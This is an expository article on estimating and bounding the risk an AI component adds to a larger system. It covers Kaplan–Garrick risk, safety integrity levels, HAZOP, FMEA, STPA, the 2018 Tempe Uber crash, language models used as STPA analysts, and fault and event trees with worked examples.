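# Calculating and bounding the risk that an AI component adds to a larger system

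## Risk, hazards and the system around an AI component

Quantitative risk analysis, a part of safety engineering, estimates how likely a system is to cause harm, and how much harm. Analysts now apply it to systems that contain an AI component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include an image classifier, a learned controller or an agent built on a language model. An AI component causes harm only through its surrounding system, which consists of the other software, machinery, people, institutions and physical environment that turn its outputs into consequences.

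The harm caused by a component's errors depends on the system around it, as an example with invented round numbers shows. A classifier decides whether a picture contains a person, and it gets one picture in 1,000 wrong. Ten million people use it to sort their photo albums, each adding 1,000 pictures a year. It misfiles ten million pictures a year, and the only harm is that people take a little longer to find them. The same classifier is also used in the emergency brakes of ten million cars. On average, once in 1,000 years of driving, a person steps in front of a given car in such a way that only the automatic brake can prevent a collision. The fleet therefore has 10,000 such emergencies a year, and if the brake acts on a single picture in each, it fails in ten of them. That is a millionth of the number of album errors, but each failure causes a collision that can injure someone.

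Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use similar reasoning in *AI safety is not a model property*, where they object to the common assumption that safety resides in the AI model itself. A reply from the same year, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, defends some safety measures at the level of the model and places others in the system or its deployment. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Halving the classifier's error rate would halve the ten missed emergencies, so work on the component can lower the risk, but calculating the figure of ten also required information about the system around the classifier.

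### Scenarios, consequences and hazards

The standard definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each scenario *s* goes into a table with its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole table:

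R = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1 to N

The consequence *x* measures severity, in deaths, injuries, money or several of these. For one car over one year, a line of the table might list a low-speed collision after the braking system fails to detect a pedestrian, with a probability of four in ten million and a broken leg as the consequence. Another line might list a high-speed collision, with a probability of one in ten million and a death as the consequence.

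Kaplan and Garrick represent risk as a curve. They sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities from the worst end, so that each point on the "risk curve" gives the probability of damage at least that great. They reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because the product gives only the average damage, which is the same for one death every year as for a thousand deaths once in a thousand years. They also add a final line, "other", to their table of scenarios to cover those that nobody has thought of.

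Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the difference between a hazard and a risk with an ocean crossing, which carries great risk in a rowboat and little on the liner Queen Elizabeth, though the hazard is the same. Engineers who analyse particular machines need a narrower definition of a hazard. In *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment. A chemical plant that has released toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the gas away from the town. For the car, the hazard is closing on a person without braking. The classifier misreading the picture is one possible cause of that hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who list component faults when identifying hazards tend to overlook less obvious causes. A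 dirty lens or a driver who has switched the system off would put the car in the same state.

### From one demand to a fleet

A demand is an occasion on which a component has to act correctly to prevent harm, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen one. Call that probability *p* and the number of demands a year *d*. The expected number of failures a year is then

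*h* = *p* × *d*

For one car, *p* is one in 1,000 and *d* is one in 1,000, so *h* is one in a million per year. For ten million cars, *h* is ten per year. Engineers also rearrange the formula to find out how reliable a safeguard has to be, using the form *p* = *h* / *d* that appears in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*. If a regulator would tolerate two missed emergencies a year in the whole fleet, the brake may fail on no more than two demands in 10,000, which is a fifth of the classifier's failure rate.

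The fleet figure is an expected count, not a probability. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. The expected count is ten whether or not the misses are independent, but the spread around it depends on independence. If a single software weakness causes most of the misses, the fleet may have two years with few or no misses and then thirty in a fortnight of low winter sun.

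Some safeguards act so often, or so continuously, that counting demands makes little sense, and for these engineers state dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, has target bands for both measures, which the certifier Intertek (2026) tabulates by "safety integrity level":

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
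|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

One failure in 1,000 demands is the lowest failure probability in level 2, and the regulator's two in 10,000 would require level 3. Converting a figure from one column to the other requires the demand rate.

### Errors and failures, estimates and bounds

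So far, every misclassified picture has counted as a brake failure. In real systems the link is less direct, so we distinguish an error, which is a wrong output of the component, from a failure, which occurs when the system as a whole does not do what it must. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the brake fires whenever one of them seems to show a person. On an empty road, a classifier that errs once in 1,000 pictures would trigger 36 emergency stops an hour. The designers therefore require, say, ten positive pictures in a row. False stops become rare, provided errors do not persist from one picture to the next, but a single miss among the ten now delays the brake when somebody is there. With the same classifier, the new rule makes false stops less likely and delayed braking more likely, so each kind of failure needs its own probability.

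A system can also fail when every part does what its designers asked. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to cut the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. High reliability in the parts therefore does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. In Leveson's earlier definitions, which the system-safety researcher Ladkin quotes, reliability is the probability that a component performs its intended function for a prescribed time under stipulated conditions, and safety is freedom from accidents or losses.

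Any of these probabilities may be an estimate or a bound. An estimate is the analyst's best figure on realistic assumptions, and the truth can lie on either side of it. A bound is a figure that the true probability does not exceed if the stated assumptions hold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator of nuclear power, draws much the same line in its glossary of risk terms: a best estimate leans neither towards caution nor towards optimism, whereas a bounding analysis must meet or exceed the worst of all credible outcomes, in frequency as well as in severity. (A good deal of judgement hides in "credible".)

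An estimate and a bound can differ by many orders of magnitude. The brake in the earlier example fires if any one of ten pictures shows a person, so it misses a pedestrian only when the classifier gets all ten wrong. An analyst who assumes the errors are independent multiplies ten factors of one in 1,000 and estimates the chance of a miss at 10⁻³⁰. An analyst who assumes nothing about how the errors are related can still argue that ten wrong pictures are no more likely than one, which gives a bound of one in 1,000. If a dark coat against a dark hedge causes the first error, it will probably cause the other nine, and then the true chance is close to the bound.

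*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how nuclear engineers disagreed about the risk of a failed emergency shutdown. In 1969, the safety consultant E. P. Epler estimated that a reactor had a disturbance requiring emergency shutdown about once a year and that shutdown failed about once in 1,000 demands, so a fleet of 1,000 reactors could expect one such failure every year. Epler's figure allowed for common-cause failures, in which one shared defect disables several redundant parts together. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds of failure below one in 400 trillion, while other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

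An AI component's "contribution" to risk can mean three things. It can mean a share, the fraction of the total risk that lies in scenarios where the component errs. It can mean a worst case, the risk the system would carry if the component behaved as badly as possible. Or it can mean a difference, the risk with the component minus the risk without it. These can differ even in sign. In the fleet of cars, all ten missed emergencies involve a classifier error, so the classifier's share is 100 per cent. Yet without automatic brakes, nothing would have stopped the cars in any of the 10,000 emergencies, so the difference is negative.

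### The origins of probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers first used numbers of this sort in aerospace. According to Wellock, Bell Labs devised the fault tree in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. By 1971, NASA and the aircraft makers had usable tools of this kind. The nuclear industry badly needed them. A 1957 study at Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that a severe reactor accident, close to the worst case, could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The study had no usable probability for such an accident, because it had little more than a poll of experts to base one on.

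The US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to supply the probability. About 60 people worked for three years on what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale application of fault trees and event trees. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard, in the opposite direction to a fault tree. In the regulator's textbook example, the initiating event is a jump from an aeroplane, and the tree branches on whether the main parachute opens and, if not, whether the reserve does.

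Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year across the 100 reactors they expected by 1980. Many in the Commission had assumed one in a million. The team found that minor leaks, human error and common-cause failures mattered more than the large accidents designers had planned for. The study still drew harsh criticism. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short official history, an outside review praised the method but found some of the calculations "indefensible" and the summary misleadingly reassuring about uncertainty, and the regulator disowned the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island followed two months later. Its causes included a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as risks. The method later regained acceptance as probabilistic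 risk assessment. The National Research Council's *Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (1991) sets it out in five steps, which start with listing hazards, include building the two kinds of tree, and end with calculating how uncertain the result is.

### What a learned component changes

This method suits pumps because engineers know what a pump is for, what is inside it and how often pumps of its type break. They can also split a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine the failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a neural network can't be split into parts like these. Its decision logic is opaque, "evolved rather than designed". There is also no complete specification to check it against. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a person, which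 is why engineers train a classifier instead. Jackson and colleagues see the same problem on a larger scale, because classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can name the ways of failing in advance, while language models working in open-ended settings can fail in ways that conceal the error.

Leveson and Thomas raise a more basic objection, that probabilities apply only to random failures and software failures are not random. They are right that a fixed classifier gives the same picture the same answer every time, but the pictures it receives vary. "One error in 1,000" therefore describes a classifier together with a stream of pictures, and the example of the albums and the cars was slightly wrong to use the same figure for both. The error rate on pedestrians at dusk may be ten times higher or lower than on holiday snapshots in sunshine. Kaplan and Garrick offer a further reply. They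 treat probability as a measure of somebody's state of knowledge, so an analyst who does not know which pictures will come can assign a probability to a deterministic program's errors.

Retraining a component makes even a well-measured risk figure uncertain. Rasmussen's team declined to extrapolate their result to the 1,000 reactors that might be running in the year 2000, because later reactors would differ from those they had studied, though they expected the differences to be improvements. An updated classifier also differs from its predecessor, but nothing guarantees that it makes fewer errors on the images that matter, and the update may reach all ten million cars in one night.

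A general-purpose model has no single context of use, so there is no demand rate to put into *h* = *p* × *d*. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe traditional safety assessment as "downstream" because it examines a system in its context of use, including details such as road layout and weather. They contrast this with "upstream" work on frontier models, which examines dangers beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. Wisakanto and colleagues estimate both likelihood and severity in coarse bands, each an order of magnitude wide. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers of the most advanced models, but Jackson and colleagues report that the field has not agreed on what that is.

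## Finding the ways an AI component can lead to harm

An analyst can calculate a probability only for a scenario that somebody has written down. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, points out that a risk model often labels only some of a machine's possible states as safe or dangerous. Counting every unlabelled state as safe may underestimate the risk, while counting them all as dangerous can leave the machine with nothing it is allowed to do. Engineers therefore search for scenarios systematically before they calculate anything, and most of their search methods are older than machine learning.

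### HAZOP and the underwater vehicle

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes and lists the attributes of each node and of the flows between them. The team then combines every attribute with a set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "part of". Each combination that makes sense is a possible deviation from what the designers intended, and the team records its causes, consequences and remedies. For a cooling pipe, combining "no" with "flow" gives "no cooling water", and the team works out what could stop the water and what would then overheat. The procedure is tedious, but it makes the team consider more than the accidents its members remember.

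Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply HAZOP to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables and then docks by itself. Its AI component is a neural network that finds and labels objects in camera images. One data flow they analyse runs from this network to the software that avoids obstacles and plans the path. They apply the guide word "wrong value" to the flow's "data value" attribute and identify misclassification as a cause. The consequences they list are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to the equipment, a collision with it, and a failed inspection. The remedies are acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and a rule that the vehicle keeps the maximum safe distance whenever it is uncertain.

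Dong and colleagues also write out chains of events to show how a wrong label becomes a collision, which a table row does not explain. The vehicle has to keep a minimum distance from any equipment it has recognised. Suppose the network labels a pipeline as something else. The path planner may then set way-points too close to the pipe, and the controller uses the thrusters to follow that path. The vehicle loses its safe distance even though the planner, the controller and the thrusters have all worked correctly. The same chain later forms one path through the vehicle's fault tree. Writing it out also reveals a weakness in one of the remedies, the rule about keeping the maximum distance. That rule applies only when the vehicle is uncertain, but a network can be wrong with high confidence.

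For a learned component, the entry "wrong value" covers many different mistakes. The simulated tank contains six kinds of object, so the network can mistake one kind for another in 30 ways, and the row doesn't specify which images would cause which mistake. Some mistakes also matter more than others. In an example from Dong and colleagues, labelling a red traffic light green is dangerous, while labelling a green light red only hurts performance.

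Qi and colleagues tried to extend the analysis of the same vehicle by repeating the HAZOP at three levels: the whole vehicle, the process that produced the network, and the network's interior. They added guide words such as "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label. For the labelling stage, for example, they list "wrong label" as a cause of low accuracy and checking the labels as the remedy. They call such entries latent hazards because a mislabelled training image can cause harm only when a vehicle acts on the network's output.

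The analysis becomes less useful as it goes deeper. Inside the network, the entries include an unsuitable filter size and a learning rate that is too large. These can make a network perform badly in general, but they do not help predict which pipeline the finished network will fail to recognise. Qi and colleagues link the levels by matching guide words, and they concede that the choice of guide words is subjective.

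### Failure modes and risk scores

Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system instead of the flows between them. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail, traces the effect of each failure on the whole and, in many versions, scores the failures. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) combines this analysis with HAZOP, fault trees and a method that multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards. Its worked example is a self-driving cart that carries materials around a factory. The proposal comes from the science division of the UK's Health and Safety Executive, which funded the work but has not made it policy.

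For the HAZOP, Chambers adds guide words that include "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". For example, "misinterpretation" leads to an entry for a cart that reads a reflective floor as open space, "overconfidence" to one for a path planner that attempts a risky manoeuvre because it overestimates its clearance, and "drift" to one for performance that declines as the factory changes. These are better prompts than "wrong value" because each suggests a condition under which the component would go wrong. "Overconfidence" would also have drawn attention to the weakness in the underwater vehicle's distance rule.

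In the failure mode analysis, Chambers scores each failure for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three scores:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Contaminated training data | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Path planner fails to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
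| Attack on the sensor input | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The product of the scores helps a team decide what to work on first, but it is not a probability or an expected loss. The scores are positions on a scale, so a severity of 10 does not mean twice the harm of a 5. In the table, the attack has the highest severity but ranks below a planning fault whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys.

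Chambers calculates a frequency for one scenario, a collision after the cart's navigation has drifted. The drift causes a navigation error once in ten years. For a collision to follow, four safeguards must all fail: an internal anomaly detector (which fails one time in ten), a remote override by a human operator (one in ten), a separate laser-based collision-avoidance system (one in 100) and an emergency stop button (one in ten). Multiplying these figures gives one collision in a million years, a tenth of the target rate. But Chambers warns that the detector may fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data, and that the override and the button both need an operator who is paying attention. If the detector adds no protection and one distracted person is responsible for both human safeguards, the result is one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate. Chambers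 concludes that analysts cannot simply assume that safeguards are independent.

The exercise left out hardware faults, and one conceptual example cannot show whether the new guide words find hazards that an experienced team would have missed with the old ones.

### STPA

HAZOP and failure mode analysis both look for something that departs from the design. Leveson developed STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, to find accidents in which every part may behave as designed. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

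1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and of the feedback that returns. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation.
3. They examine each command for four ways of being unsafe. It may be absent when the system needs it. It may be present when it causes a hazard. It may come too early, too late or out of order. Or it may stop too soon or last too long.
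4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely, or why a hazard could arise even though the controller gave the right command.

Much of the fourth step concerns the controller's process model, its internal representation of whatever it controls. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, applies the idea to an accident like the Mars Polar Lander's. The unsafe control action is disabling the thruster while the spacecraft is still in the air, and the controller does this because its process model wrongly shows the spacecraft as landed. An analyst can write this scenario without assuming that any part is broken.

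The four steps produce a list of scenarios and of constraints that would prevent them, but no probabilities. A hazard counts no matter how rare its worst-case conditions are. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that even a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

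Leveson cites evaluations and controlled studies in which STPA found more causal scenarios than older methods, though these don't show that it finds all of them. Qi and colleagues, however, consider HAZOP easier to carry out and clearer to explain. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write the scenarios, partly to help beginners, who get stuck at that step, and partly to let reviewers look for gaps.

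### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system built by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

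The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then alternated between the two before labelling her a bicycle for a time. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency.

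It then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. (The rule of ten positive pictures in the earlier braking example also delays braking to avoid false alarms.) During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard, and the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was supposed to take over. No alert told her that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if this would avoid the collision entirely without exceeding a set limit on deceleration. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

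The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB's findings fit the categories of STPA as follows:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Does not slow for a person crossing between junctions | Absent | The software had lost her track, and its design made no allowance for people crossing there |
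| Driving system | Holds back the brakes for a second in an emergency | Too late | Engineers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms |
| Safety driver | Brakes 0.7 seconds after impact | Too late | She was looking down and had no earlier alert |
| Uber's engineers | Have Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Present when hazardous | The two radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands |
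| Uber's supervisors | Do not review video of the driver | Absent | They made spot checks rarely, mostly after a reported infraction |

The investigators found no relevant mechanical defect, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure. The classifier made labelling errors, which a HAZOP team could have entered under "wrong value". But the system tracked an object in the road until the crash, and a car can avoid an object without knowing whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian. The errors became fatal because of the rule that erased the object's history, the delay before braking and the lack of a working backup.

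Volvo later simulated its own braking system in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The NTSB also judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. An STPA analyst would not need to choose a main cause, because the analyst writes a separate constraint for each row of the table.

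Such a table is easy to fill in after a crash, and doing so does not prove that STPA would have prevented this one. But some people at Uber already knew about the scenario. Uber's training course prepared safety drivers for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and the drivers told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. The software did not cover this situation. Uber's test division had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety, so nobody had the specific duty of checking the software against what the drivers knew.

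To turn the table into a probability, an analyst would need to know, among other things, how often people cross there, how often their labels keep changing, and how often the safety driver looks away. The video shows only the last of these, and only for one driver on one trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

### Language models as analysts

Because STPA produces long lists, researchers have delegated some of the writing to language models. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system and lists of losses and hazards, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. The researchers report that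 in earlier studies with older models, about half of the outputs or fewer were correct.

The score for the loss scenarios is too high. The list of hazards included some from systems other than the wheel brakes, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these. The judges rated all 22 correct and useful, including one in which a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The test material also came from the published *STPA Handbook*, which the model may have seen in training. More importantly, the judges rated only what the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't measure how many hazards it missed.

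A second experiment provides a little evidence about omissions. For each of 75 pairs of a hazard and a loss from the handbook, the model had to decide whether the hazard could lead to the loss. It found every link marked in the handbook and proposed others, several of which were sound. For instance, it linked unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient to physical injury to a non-patient, which the handbook does not. A model can therefore catch links that people missed for hazards already on the list, which is easier than finding new hazards.

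In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) treat the analysis tool itself as a possible source of danger. They note that language models cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". They used STPA to derive 29 rules for such tools, of which 21 cover the content of the analysis and eight cover record-keeping and other controls. Adding the 21 content rules to the model's instructions raised the average safety score on 20 adversarial test prompts by 79 per cent. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not have this effect.

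When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of Claude models that included Opus 4.8 reproduced 18 of the 21 content rules and all eight of the others. A weaker pair reproduced 12 of the content rules and three of the others, so the quality of the analysis depends heavily on the model. A program checked the results by searching for set wording, so the figures measure how much of a known list each pair reproduced, not how well it would find unlisted hazards.

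The tool guards against one kind of omission by using ordinary software to create four blank entries for every control action, one for each way the action can be unsafe. The model has to fill each entry or justify leaving it out. But the model has no such template when it writes the control structure, which is where the software gets the actions. If the model left Uber's supervisors out of the control structure for the Tempe car, the software would create no entry for their failure to review the video.

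## Fault trees and event trees with an AI component in them

To calculate a probability from the scenarios that HAZOP or STPA produces, engineers usually arrange them as a fault tree, with the unwanted outcome (the top event) at the top. The US aviation and nuclear regulators both require fault trees, according to *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a formal language for querying them.

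As a worked example, an invented delivery vehicle has to stop for 100 obstacles a year. Its AI component, a learned detector, looks for obstacles in camera images and triggers the brakes, but it misses one obstacle in 1,000. A separate stop guard with its own distance sensor also triggers the brakes when something is close, and it fails one time in 100. Both rely on the same brakes, which fail once in a million stops. The top event is a collision with an obstacle.

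### Gates and cut sets

The tree joins failures with two kinds of gate. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The failures at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events.

```
Collision  (OR)
 ├─ Brakes fail                  1 in 1,000,000
 └─ Nothing orders a stop  (AND)
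     ├─ Detector misses          1 in 1,000
     └─ Guard fails              1 in 100
```

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the probability rule for each gate:

AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the guard fails independently of the detector, the AND gate gives 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. (If the guard failed on every obstacle that the detector missed, the result would be 10⁻³, a hundred times higher.) The OR gate adds brake failure, which gives 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻¹¹, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per obstacle. With 100 obstacles a year, the expected number of collisions is 1.1 × 10⁻³ a year, or about one in 900 years of driving.

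The choice of gate can matter more than the quality of the component. In the earlier emergency brake example, braking on any one positive picture out of ten puts the classifier's misses under an AND gate, while waiting for ten in a row puts them under an OR gate. Nicoletti and colleagues also define a voting gate, whose output fails if at least *k* of its *N* inputs fail. This gate would describe the rules in between.

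A cut set is a set of basic events that causes the top event if they all occur. It is minimal if no smaller set within it would also cause the top event. The delivery vehicle has two minimal cut sets, {brakes fail} and {detector misses, guard fails}. All three failures together also cause a collision, but that set is not minimal. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure, and an analyst can find it without knowing any probabilities.

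For a large tree, software usually lists the minimal cut sets, multiplies the probabilities within each, and adds up the products:

P(top event) ≈ Σᵢ P(Mᵢ), where P(Mᵢ) is the product of the probabilities of the basic events in cut set Mᵢ

This is the rare-event approximation. It ignores the chance that two cut sets occur together, so the sum can be too high but not too low, provided the tree is complete and the events within each cut set are independent. For the vehicle, the error is one part in a million. NASA considers the method accurate when the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1, which holds for most hardware but not for every AI component. If a software agent can fail through either of two independent errors, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the sum is 0.7 but the true probability is 0.58. An analyst can avoid the approximation by splitting the tree into mutually exclusive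 combinations of events, as a binary decision diagram does.

### Running forwards from the obstacle

In the vehicle's event tree, the initiating event is an obstacle in its path. The probability at each branch is conditional on everything that has happened before it. The delivery vehicle has five paths:

| Detector | Guard | Brakes | Outcome | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | Not needed | Work | Normal stop | 99.9 |
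| Sees | Not needed | Fail | Collision | 0.0001 |
| Misses | Acts | Work | Late, hard stop | 0.099 |
| Misses | Acts | Fail | Collision | 0.0000001 |
| Misses | Fails | Not used | Collision | 0.001 |

The three collision paths add up to 0.0011 a year, the same as the fault tree's result. The event tree also includes outcomes that the fault tree leaves out, such as late, hard stops. These happen about once in ten years for one vehicle and 99 times a year in a fleet of 1,000. Each stop could throw the load forward or cause a car behind to run into the vehicle. The operator can also use the stops to count the detector's misses long before there are enough collisions to count.

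Engineers often use the two trees together. The event tree sets out the sequence of events, and a fault tree under each branch breaks down a failure such as "brakes fail" into leaks, worn pads and broken wires. Neither tree handles timing well. A detector that misses an obstacle in one picture gets another chance in the next, when the vehicle is closer, and a single yes-or-no branch leaves this out.

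### How much of the risk runs through the AI component

Importance measures rank the basic events by their effect on the top event. Let P be the probability of the top event, P₁ the same probability if a given basic event is certain to happen, and P₀ the probability if it cannot happen. NASA describes four measures:

- Fussell–Vesely importance is the part of P that comes from cut sets containing the event. Divided by P, it gives a share.
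- Risk achievement worth is the increase from P to P₁, often stated as the ratio P₁/P.
- Risk reduction worth is the decrease from P to P₀, often stated as the ratio P/P₀.
- Birnbaum importance is P₁ − P₀, the rate at which P changes with the probability of the event.

For the delivery vehicle they come out as follows:

| | Detector misses | Guard fails | Brakes fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fussell–Vesely share | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
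| Risk achievement ratio | 909 | 91 | 90,909 |
| Risk reduction ratio | 11 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 |

The detector's share is 10⁻⁵ divided by 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 91 per cent. The guard's share is also 91 per cent, because the two failures belong to the same cut set. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so they can't be used to divide the risk among the components. Making either the detector or the guard perfect would cut the risk to one eleventh of its current value.

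The risk achievement ratio gives the worst case for the failure in the tree. If the detector missed every obstacle, the probability of a collision would rise to 0.01 per obstacle, about 900 times its present value, and the vehicle would have about one collision a year. This figure depends entirely on the guard, and assumes that the guard would work equally well if it had to act 100 times a year. At present it has to act once in ten years. Failures outside the tree might do more damage than missing every obstacle, for example if the detector made the vehicle brake for shadows on a motorway, or if a component could switch the guard off.

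The detector's Birnbaum importance of 0.01 is almost exactly the guard's failure probability. The guard lets through about one of every 100 extra misses by the detector.

None of the four measures compares the vehicle's risk with what it would be without the AI. Risk reduction worth compares the detector with a perfect one, but the detector replaced a human driver. Suppose the driver missed one obstacle in 500 and had the same guard and brakes. A second tree then gives a risk of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per obstacle, so the AI has nearly halved it, even though 91 per cent of what remains involves a failure of the AI.

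According to NASA, fewer than a fifth of the basic events in many past analyses contributed more than 90 per cent of the top event's probability. The events' importances also fell into groups that differed by orders of magnitude, so ranking them did not require precise data. Trees for AI systems do not always have this property. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) drew a fault tree with 29 basic events for collisions of a self-driving car. They used a probabilistic network to divide a total budget of 100 FIT (100 failures in a billion hours) among the events. Perception received 46.06 FIT, and they concluded that it was the largest contributor to the risk.

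That conclusion mostly reflects how the analysts drew the tree. Eighteen of the basic events can each cause a collision alone. Their rates range from 4.4 to 6.6 FIT and add up to exactly 100 FIT. Eight of the 18 events (44 per cent) belong to perception, so its share would be nearly the same if all the rates were equal. If the analysts had drawn "failure to detect existing objects" and "misclassification" as one event with a similar rate, perception would have looked safer. Another problem is that an AND gate joins the five sensors, which implies that a car with no working camera, laser scanner or radar is still safe as long as its satellite navigation works.

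### Where the basic probabilities come from

For parts that wear or break over time, analysts assume a constant failure rate λ and calculate the probability of failure within a time *t* as 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. For parts that act on demand, they enter a probability of failure directly. NASA uses the second method for human errors, and it also suits a detector that must recognise an obstacle when one appears.

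NASA ranks records of the same component in actual use as the best source of data, followed by records of a similar component, with standard handbooks last. It also warns that differences between the conditions under which the data were collected and those of the new application can cause much more uncertainty than a small sample.

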